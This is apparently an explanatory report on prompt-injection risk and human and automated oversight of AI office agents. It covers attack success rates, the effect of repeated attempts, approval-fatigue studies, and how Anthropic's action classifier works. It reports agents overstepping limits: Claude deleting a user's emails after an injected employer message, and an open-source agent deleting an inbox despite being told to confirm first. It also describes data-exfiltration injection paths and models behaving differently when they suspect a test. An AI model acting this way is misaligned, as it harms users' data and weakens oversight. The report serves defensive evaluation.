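The status update has three such sources, not counting tool descriptions, which come from companies the manager has chosen to trust: the local notes, the Asana tasks and the supplier's website. The update's four kinds of exit are edits to shared pages and tasks, web forms, links and permitted network addresses. Connecting email adds a source, because strangers can write to the inbox, and an exit, because the agent can send messages. Connecting a calendar adds another source.

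| Setup | Sources | Exits | Possible paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source and one exit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Status update | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Status update with email | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Status update with email and calendar | 5 | 5 | 25 |

Connecting email adds 8 paths, although the manager may think of it as one more service. Text from any existing source could leave by email, and text in an email could reach any existing exit. Removing one exit from the largest setup would close 5 paths.

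The result is an upper bound for the sources and exits on the list, because controls block some of the pairs. For example, the limits on web fetch stop the agent from sending data to an address that an attacker just made up, and Cowork's proxy blocks uploads that use an attacker's key. Other controls work only if the model, an automated check or the user notices the problem.

The paths also differ greatly in risk, so 25 paths are not necessarily 25 times as dangerous as one. A public form that feeds into Asana is much easier for an attacker to use than a file written by a colleague. And the list may be incomplete. Before Rehberger's discovery, hardly any Claude user would have counted Anthropic's own address as an exit for data.

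## How often injected instructions succeed

Researchers measure how likely an attack is to work with the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. In Anthropic's browser tests, this rate fell from almost one in four in August 2025 to about zero a year later. Much of the improvement seems real, but Anthropic changed the test during that year. An attacker who can keep trying also succeeds more often than the single-attempt rate suggests.

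### Training and probes

Two defenses act before Claude proposes an action. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards for good behavior. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognizing them and refusing to comply, even when they sound official or urgent. If the training works, Claude treats the planted note on the supplier's order page as part of the page, not as a request from the manager, and keeps looking for the delivery date.

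Anthropic draws the attacks it uses in training from a growing library. According to its *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company collects them from automated attackers, monitoring of real use and outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to improve later models and the other safeguards.

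Training a model on a larger collection of attacks doesn't always protect it better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They ran two automated attack tools against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks, and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions with three attacks that neither had seen. In the worst case, the version trained on the larger collection obeyed the attacker in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other version.

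Forty tasks is a small sample, and the team chose tasks where simple attacks already worked on the unprotected model. But the larger collection also did worse in three of the four setups they tried. The team attributes this at least partly to how an attack tool works: it finds one good trick, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task, and rewords it thousands of times. A model trained on those attacks may learn to resist that trick and little else. So the variety of techniques in Anthropic's library probably matters more than its size.

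The other early defense uses probes that scan tool results for likely injections before Claude acts on them. When a probe finds one, the software warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if needed, to check with the user. Claude would still receive the delivery date from the supplier's page, along with a warning about the text around it.

Some detectors instead discard any document they flag. The Waterloo team tested one of these, PromptGuard. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more injections than the team's own defense, but the agent finished the user's task only about 16% of the time because the discarded documents contained data it needed. Adding a warning avoids much of this data loss, but the model may still follow the injected instructions.

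### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic's best results also include the effect of the action classifier, the model that checks proposed actions in Auto mode. The table shows the company's measurements at each stage.

| Date | Test | Model | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| August 2025 | Four browser-specific types of attack | Pilot version | 35.7% | 0% |
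| November 2025 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | Older test, now retired | Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 | 0% | Not needed |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with probes from November 2025 |
| August 2026 | Same stronger attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, with probes and action classifier |
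| August 2026 | Same stronger attacks | Sonnet 5 | – | 0%, with probes and action classifier |
| August 2026 | Same stronger attacks | Fable 5 | – | 0.3%, with probes and action classifier |

*Piloting Claude in Chrome* says Anthropic ran all its attack tests for the pilot in an experimental autonomous mode. By default, Claude asked pilot users before high-risk actions such as purchases. One successful attack used an email posing as a message from the user's employer, with a request to clear out the mailbox, supposedly for security. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation. Anthropic measured the 11.2% figure after adding mitigations, including instructions about sensitive data. The separate set of browser-specific attacks included form fields invisible to people and text hidden in a tab's title.

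The November test used an automated attacker that combined many techniques known to work. The safeguards from the original launch reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic wrote at the time that even a 1% rate was a "meaningful risk".

By August 2026, no attack in the test Anthropic first developed for the pilot succeeded against its newest models in Cowork, even without probes or the classifier. The test could no longer show progress, so Anthropic retired it and reported results on harder attacks.

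The rates for the harder test count only attacks that "reached the model", meaning that Claude encountered the malicious text. Suppose attackers plant instructions on 100 pages, and Claude opens 50 of them and obeys on 5. The success rate is then 10% among attacks that reached the model and 5% among all those planted. The higher figure is the relevant one for the supplier's order page, because the agent has to read that page to do its job.

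This way of counting also affects the comparison between models. Anthropic says that fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 because of how it went about its tasks. The gap between Opus 4.5 (17.6%) and Opus 5 (3.8%) would therefore be smaller if the rates were calculated over all planted attacks.

Other changes to the test between November 2025 and August 2026 also make the results hard to compare directly. Anthropic began running the models with extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts. The model that had graded the November results was no longer available, so the company adopted a more capable grading system and had people review the successful attacks, which produced fewer false alarms. The change is clearest in the rate for Opus 4.5 before safeguards, which rose from 8.0% to 17.6%, probably mainly because the attacks were harder.

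Comparisons within the August 2026 test are more reliable. The same attacks succeeded almost 80% less often against Opus 5 without safeguards than against Opus 4.5, which suggests that the training helped a great deal.

In November 2025, the improved safeguards for Opus 4.5 cut successful attacks by more than 80%. Against the new attacks, the strongest safeguards from that time cut the success rate by only about 5%, from 17.6% to 16.7%. Some of the difference may come from changes in settings and grading, but it is consistent with detectors working best on attacks similar to those their makers already know. The probes that now help produce a 0% rate may also become less effective when attackers develop new techniques.

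The 0% rate also depends on the action classifier, so it may not apply if a manager uses Skip mode or sets connector tools to "Always allow".

### Newer models and other companies

Anthropic also reports injection tests in its system cards, the documents that companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to the system card, attacks on browser agents using Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent random samples with one attack each, this result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the usual 95% level. Real attackers, however, look for whatever works instead of picking at random.

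Progress has not been steady either. Anthropic found Opus 4.8, from May 2026, somewhat less robust to injection than Opus 4.7, although its safeguards closed the gap in practice. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting injection. A company that upgrades its agent's model therefore can't assume that the newer one resists attacks better.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it includes. But Anthropic warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. In tests without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. This matters for attacks like the one in the phishing test at Anthropic, where the malicious instructions came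 through the user.

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for indirect attacks, which are hidden in content from other people, such as web pages and emails. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of these attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

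OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a company that builds tools and tests for attacking AI systems. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that the 15-attempt rate in a Gray Swan test was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude may therefore be harder to redirect than OpenAI's models, but the two companies' tests may have used different attacks and safeguards.

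Gray Swan's benchmark covers coding, computer use and other tools, so its results don't measure how often attacks succeed against ChatGPT Work's cloud browser specifically. The part on tool use is probably the closest of these tests to the manager's Notion and Asana connectors. OpenAI used to run an injection test called "Connectors" but dropped it because recent models scored near the maximum. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, that test used known attacks, so a high score would be weak evidence of how a model handles a new kind of instruction in an Asana task.

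The same comparison, from spring 2026, listed no published injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* explains how the company tests auto browse, the feature that lets an agent use websites in Chrome. Google built thousands of simulated sites and routes the agent's requests to them, while the agent sees the normal web addresses. Engineers can therefore repeat dangerous tests without harming real accounts. The method is sensible, but customers need the resulting success rates to compare Google's agent with the others.

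### What repeated attempts do

A stranger can send the manager 20 emails as easily as one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, each one fails with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a rate of 3.8%, an attacker with 20 tries succeeds at least once about 54% of the time.

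| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 20 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2% (pilot with mitigations) | 91% | Almost 100% |
| 3.8% (Opus 5 without safeguards) | 54% | 98% |
| 0.3% (Fable 5 with safeguards) | 6% | 26% |

An attacker needs 18 tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once at a 3.8% success rate, and 231 at 0.3%. The safeguards therefore make an attack much more laborious, but that may not deter a criminal who can send thousands of automated messages.

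In practice, the attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 5% could mean that an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on each try in every scenario. It could also mean that the attack always succeeds in one scenario in 20 and never succeeds in the other 19. In the second case, repeating the attack 100 times in the same randomly chosen scenario would leave its chance of success at 5%.

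Real results fall somewhere in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for one, 10 and 100 attempts with very strong attacks. The formula starts from the rate for one attempt:

| Attempts against Opus 4.5 | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

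The formula works fairly well for 10 attempts but greatly overestimates the result for 100, probably because in some scenarios almost everything the attackers tried failed. Still, attacks on a model that looked quite safe after one attempt succeeded in most cases after 100.

VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success without safeguards would have passed 78.6% on the eighth attempt. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, which shows how much the success rate depends on what the agent is doing.

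Dependence can also help the attacker, who can learn from each failure and improve the next attempt. Attackers usually cannot watch a victim's account, but they can practice on their own subscription and send out only the version that worked. If it succeeds there, it will probably also succeed against many other people who use the same model and settings. Successful attacks would then come in clusters, with almost no victims for months and a large number in the week after someone discovers a new technique.

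If Anthropic detects an attack in real use, it can add the attack to the library and update its safeguards, so an attacker's later attempts might face a better defense than the first.

### Tests by outsiders

The most useful outside tests let attackers revise their instructions after failing. In the Waterloo study, researchers built a defense called PIPETTE, which collects attacks that use different techniques and then trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. They tested it on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for tool-using agents. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. When attackers could rewrite their instructions over about 250 tries, they succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks the researchers had selected as especially vulnerable.

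Those two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the gap does not measure the effect of rewriting alone. The study also used small models, not Claude or GPT-6. But it shows that an agent can be better protected without completing fewer tasks. In tests without attacks, the hardened model completed 64.95% of its tasks, slightly more than the original model's 61.86%.

Researchers at the University of Washington examined whether agents undermine the same-origin policy, the browser rule that keeps websites from reading each other's data. They tested seven browsers with built-in agents early in 2026, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). In four, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site. If the manager's agent worked this way, a planted note on the supplier's page could lead to a leak from the company's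 payroll site. The tests identified which browsers allowed the attack but did not measure how often it would succeed.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that in June 2026 LayerX also got several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, to bypass their safety rules.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is closer to office work. The benchmark gives agents long tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, and tests whether an attacker can steal data or manipulate a system during them. PromptArmor says its attacks succeed against leading models from every provider, and that no other known benchmark has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits commercially from finding them, just as model developers benefit from low rates. Its results still suggest that a model with a zero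 attack success rate on one company's test may be vulnerable to other attacks.

### What a company's own tests leave out

Anthropic's tests are valuable because the company knows its products better than any outsider and can test safeguards that others cannot see. But it also chooses the attacks, decides what counts as a success and picks which results to publish. Anthropic did not explain in the August 2026 announcement how much the attacks in the new test overlap with the library used for training. If the overlap is large, the results would mainly show that Claude had learned to resist familiar attacks.

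How a test defines a successful attack is especially important for office tasks. If an agent copies a false delivery date into Notion and Asana, a test that looks only for stolen data or unauthorized actions might count that as a successful defense. Success rates also usually give every attack the same weight. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and says they all occurred in low-severity scenarios. A 0.3% rate would be more worrying if the successful attacks had caused bank transfers.

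Models that suspect a test may also behave differently, perhaps more carefully, so the measured success rate could be too low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Google shares this concern, so its simulated websites appear under their real addresses.

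Live testing can reduce this problem. Anthropic ran its first one-week bug bounty for prompt injection with Opus 4.8, inviting people to attack a live system. A week is short compared with the time criminals have, but independent attackers may try things the company would not think to test.

### Can a browser agent be safe?

Two days before Anthropic announced its Chrome pilot in August 2025, Willison wrote that he strongly expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025), he praised Anthropic for being open about the risks but called the 11.2% rate that remained after mitigations "catastrophic". He found it hard to imagine that such an extension could be a good idea without completely reliable protection, and he thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to judge the risks well.

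The figure he criticized is now out of date. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". The tests published the next month support that claim. Training and detectors have made a considerable difference since 2025.

But Willison's main argument was about whether the protection is completely reliable, which a lower rate does not settle. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by separating the user's text from the database command, so the database never treats that text as a command. Training and probes only make Claude less likely to mistake an outsider's text for an instruction. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes, and Anthropic still calls it a "moving target". Willison's point about users also holds, because Claude's resistance to attacks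 does not help a manager decide which accounts to leave signed in.

How much this matters depends on the harm a single failure would do. A 0.3% rate may be acceptable for looking up a delivery date in a browser signed in only to the supplier's site. It is much harder to accept if the same browser can access the company's bank account, especially when an attacker can try hundreds of times.

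## What human approval catches

In Manual mode, the manager can still block an action when Claude's training and the probes fail to stop an injected instruction. If the planted note on the supplier's order page leads Claude to try to type the project notes into the delivery inquiry form, Claude has to ask first, and the manager can refuse. In experiments, though, people approve many of the actions they should refuse, and they seem to do worse when the request gives little detail.

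### What an approval has to show

An informative approval request shows the action, its target, the data it carries and its likely consequences. Someone able to judge these things has to see the request before the action runs.

The request for approval also has to come from software that the model cannot override. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the model's input, and no other software enforced it.

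*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) sets two conditions for an approval that protects the user. An attacker who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must be for exactly the action that then runs. A "reply yes to continue" in the agent's chat fails because anyone who can write in that chat can answer. A separate approval window is better only if the agent doesn't write the text in it. Otherwise, the agent could describe the form as "Ask the supplier about delivery", and the manager would approve that description even though the form contained the project notes.

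Connector calls are easier to present for approval than browser actions. For an Asana comment, the software can take the task and the text directly from the tool call, show them to the user and then send exactly what it showed. If the call identifies the task only by a long number, the software should look up the title in Asana instead of relying on the model for it. The call also doesn't show whether outside collaborators follow the task.

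For a browser click, the manager has to look at the page to learn what the button does. The page may also change while Claude waits for an answer, which could take an hour if the manager is at lunch. The software should check the page again after the manager answers, and repeat the request if the button or the form has changed.

Even an exact description of an action doesn't help a user who can't understand it. Anthropic says that a non-technical office worker shouldn't be expected to judge shell commands such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in ".tmp" in a folder and its subfolders. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The study finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290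 user reports it examines. Of those 105, 80 involved actions that ran on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files.

### Approval rates and approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they are asked to approve more actions. Anthropic says it appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The company gave a later figure of 97% in August 2026.

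These rates alone don't prove that people are careless, because most of a coding agent's requests are harmless. If only one in 100 should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because Claude may have made fewer bad requests, or the more cautious users may have moved to other modes.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read and push back when they have something to discuss. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate does not show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

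Many people also turn the prompts off, so the 97% covers only the prompts people still see. Anthropic says that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Software that turned a run of approvals into a permanent permission might therefore be basing that permission on users' fatigue. Refusing a request may also lead to another prompt, because agents are designed to look for another way to proceed after a denial.

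The order of prompts matters too. If the manager approves all 29 calls in the status update separately, the first 16 prompts are for reading Asana tasks and looking up the delivery date. The calls whose results colleagues will see come last, after these probably harmless requests. Setting the Asana reads to "Always allow" in Manual moves the new Notion page from the 17th prompt to the fifth.

### One dangerous command among many

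An approval rate cannot show how often people miss something dangerous, because nobody knows how many of the requests were dangerous. To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

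Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. With a sample this large, chance could shift that figure by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and they might have missed the command earlier too. Fatigue can't explain all the approvals, because about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early.

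The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. They were also judging programming commands, which are harder to read than an Asana comment in plain English. Anthropic commissioned the study and used the result to support making Auto the default. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a manager using Cowork, but it is strong evidence that an approval prompt can fail most of the time even when professionals read it.

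### People supervising everyday tasks

Yan's study, which is closer to office work, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases in August 2026. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 served the user's requests and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action after reading a plain description that included the data, recipient or amount.

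This group blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and approved 94.1% of the actions the tasks required. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they understood what they were reading. Seven of their 18 requests also deserved a refusal, so refusing was a normal part of the job.

Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people in the group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers might welcome. But 12 let it read their recent bank transactions, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, although the tasks required neither.

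In a second group, a model handled eight actions and people saw 10 prompts instead of 18. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so fewer prompts did not visibly improve their judgment. However, participants took only about 11 minutes on average, so they had little time to tire.

A third group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of the overreach. People in all three groups reported similarly high control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much overreach gets through. The study has a single author, Yan, who used no real accounts or money and did not assign everyone in the third group at random.

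Other studies suggest that supervision in a browser can help but has side effects. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested web designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent, partly because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they also focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the surrounding page, so they could easily miss a planted note elsewhere on it.

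Grunde-McLaughlin et al. (2026) ran three user studies of a computer-use agent and found that a new display helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence. In an attack test, *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026) found that three non-experts said yes to between 69% and 77% of the agent's confirmation questions, though three people are too few to establish a general rate.

### When each step looks harmless

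A person can read a request carefully, understand it and still approve something they had forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note make the agent copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and the request doesn't show what the file contains or where it came from.

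The researchers tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
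| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version quotes the user's restriction, identifies the file and recipient, and states that the file was built from raw invoice rows. It links this statement to the recorded steps behind it so the reviewer can check them. It leaves the reviewer to decide whether the action is a violation.

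Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the difference in unsafe approvals could plausibly range from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. Both of the fuller prompts took at least twice as long as the short description, and people found them more demanding. Showing such a prompt for every Asana read would probably tire the user.

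Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of their decisions involved one and they had reason to be alert. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, this version did no better than the log, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either. This kind of prompt also needs software that correctly traces where the data came from. The researchers' own monitor detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test. If it misses one, the manager may take the lack of a warning as reassurance.

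### Approving an action, a plan, a site or a task

What slips through also depends on how much a single answer covers.

| What the user approves | What the user can judge | What it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| One action | The call or click about to run | Harm that appears only in combination with earlier steps |
| A plan | The websites and general approach | Bad content or harmful actions that fit the plan |
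| A website | Whether the site seems trustworthy | Most actions on that site, including canceling an order |
| A whole task | Their own request | Whatever the permissions and other safeguards allow |

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants in a live web environment. The agent took fewer problematic actions when supervision centered on a plan, but participants were not correspondingly better at stepping in once such an action became visible. Successful intervention depended partly on whether they recognized that their judgment was needed.

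Approving a plan helps protect against prompt injection. In Claude's older Chrome side panel, the user approves the plan before Claude starts work, so the supplier's page has normally had no chance to influence it. Anthropic says Claude must also ask before it departs from the plan. However, the plan cannot show the text of comments that Claude has yet to write. If Claude typed project notes into the supplier's form, it would also be doing so on an approved website, so the manager would depend on Claude to recognize the notes as sensitive and ask again.

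The Cowork version of the side panel does not give users a plan to approve, though Claude may ask a question or two before it begins. This seems a loss, given how often Claude Code users reject plans. A plan lets users correct a misunderstanding about the whole job, which is hard to do from a prompt about one click.

People can combine several methods of oversight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result afterwards. Reviewing afterwards works well for code that a developer can still change before release, but less well for an Asana comment that colleagues read as soon as it appears.

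### Twelve prompts or one preview

With 12 separate prompts for the Asana comments, the manager sees one comment at a time. Answering them all takes a minute and a half at about eight seconds per prompt, the average for Yan's first group. At the 33 seconds people needed for the most informative prompt in the invoice study, it takes more than six and a half minutes, and the manager might have preferred to write the comments themselves.

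Suppose the software instead showed all 12 drafts in one list, with each task's title beside its comment. The manager could quickly spot a comment three times as long as the others, or two comments with different delivery dates. These differences are easy to miss across 12 separate prompts. In either format, the manager would miss a false date repeated in every comment unless they checked it against another source, but with the list they would need to check only once.

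The drawback is that one careless click would release all 12 comments. With separate prompts, a manager who noticed a problem in the third could stop the remaining nine. A good preview would therefore let the manager edit or remove individual comments, and the software would have to post exactly the approved text to the listed tasks. Microsoft's option to approve all pending actions together could work similarly if it showed every message in full.

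A Cowork user can get some of the benefit by asking Claude to put the 12 drafts in a document before it posts anything. The document makes the drafts easier to compare, but the manager's approval does not ensure that the later calls will post the same text. If an injection changed a comment after the review, the manager could see the change only in a prompt that displayed the actual call.

### When nobody is there to ask

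If the manager schedules the status update for every Monday at nine, it may run while they are asleep or on a plane. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, each run is a separate Cowork session, and a user who sets up a task manually chooses its approval mode in advance. If commenting is set to "Always ask", a run could finish the Notion page without posting the comments, and the manager might not notice until a colleague asks for an update.

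To prevent this, the manager can set the task to Manual and choose "Allow for all scheduled runs" when Claude asks about the comment tool. That one answer would approve 12 comments a week, or 624 a year, before Claude had written any of them. The manager could review each run afterwards, but their colleagues would already have seen the comments.

As of April 2026, Claude Code's scheduled cloud tasks, called routines, ran without approval prompts and offered no choice of permission mode, according to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation.

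Anthropic advises Cowork users to begin with low-risk scheduled tasks, such as summaries, and to check the results after each run. It tells them not to schedule tasks that use sensitive files, send messages on their behalf or are hard to undo. By that standard, the manager should schedule only the reading and drafting, then review and post the page and comments manually. This still saves most of the time, because reviewing a finished draft on Monday morning is much quicker than collecting the information.

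### Who can be expected to notice

Anthropic's current guidance keeps the launch advice to watch for suspicious actions, which Willison called unfair to users who aren't programmers. More practically, Anthropic now also tells users not to expect to validate every command, but to watch for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files or websites they didn't mention, or doing more than they asked.

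Watching the agent work and interrupting when something looks wrong is an improvement on approving each action. A manager needs no programming knowledge to find it odd that a status update has led Claude to the payroll folder. Experienced Claude Code users already seem to work somewhat like this. They approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt Claude more often while it works. Anthropic cautions that even this approach requires users who are technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course.

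Watching for patterns does little against an attack that uses only the resources given for the task. If Claude copies private notes onto the status page, it uses only the folder and Notion workspace the manager told it to use. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents do more than asked without leaving the allowed workspace.

People who delegate work may not be looking for attacks. *Are You Sure?* (2026) argues that their main question changes from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" Anthropic encourages this attitude in its introduction to Cowork, where it says users can describe an outcome, "step away, and come back to finished work". Users can't watch for suspicious actions while they are away.

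Willison's objection therefore still seems right for most Cowork users, and clearer advice would only partly answer it. Anthropic's engineers nearly agree, writing that administrators should set an absolute, always-on boundary where an approval requires expertise the typical user lacks. Under the company's safety guidance, users are still responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including in scheduled tasks that nobody watched.

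## How automated review of actions works

In Auto mode, the action classifier reviews the actions that the manager would review in Manual. Fatigue doesn't affect it after 50 requests, and in Anthropic's tests it caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But most of the evidence comes from programming, and the classifier often misjudges whether the user really agreed to what Claude is about to do, which matters just as much in an office.

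### What the classifier reads

Anthropic built the classifier for Claude Code and has published the most detail about that version. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions, Claude's earlier tool calls (except simple lookups such as file searches) and the call waiting to run. Anthropic withholds the rest of Claude's output and the tool results.

The classifier doesn't receive Claude's own text, so the agent can't persuade it to allow a bad action by writing, for example, that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion earlier. Tool results are also left out, which keeps injected instructions away from the classifier. Suppose a manager asks Claude for a status update, and a comment in an Asana task tells Claude to email the internal project notes to an outside address. If Claude tries to send the email, the classifier receives the manager's request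 and the email call, and it can block the call without receiving the comment.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If Claude is about to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether Claude found the number in a search or made it up. Similarly, when Claude posts the status update in Asana, the classifier can't compare the delivery date with the tool result from the supplier's page, so a wrong date would probably pass.

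Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. Adding Claude's text and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went too far. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The company has since added a few selected facts to the classifier's input. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. The input also shows whether code is about to go to a public or a private repository.

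When Claude passes work to another agent, the classifier reviews Claude's instruction before that agent starts and reviews the agent's work at the end. These checks are needed because the second agent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be, so a step the user never wanted would look authorized.

### Two stages and four kinds of rule

In the first stage, the model gives a quick single-token answer, yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs, and most actions need no further review. If it does, a slower second stage gives the model the same material with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding.

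In both stages, the model applies written rules. Anthropic's configuration guide for Claude Code ranks them:

1. **Hard denials** block an action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers data exfiltration.
2. **Soft denials** block risky actions, such as mass deletion, unless an exception or the user's request permits them.
3. **Exceptions** allow routine actions that a soft denial would otherwise block.
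4. **User intent** overrides a remaining soft denial if the user specifically asked for that exact action.

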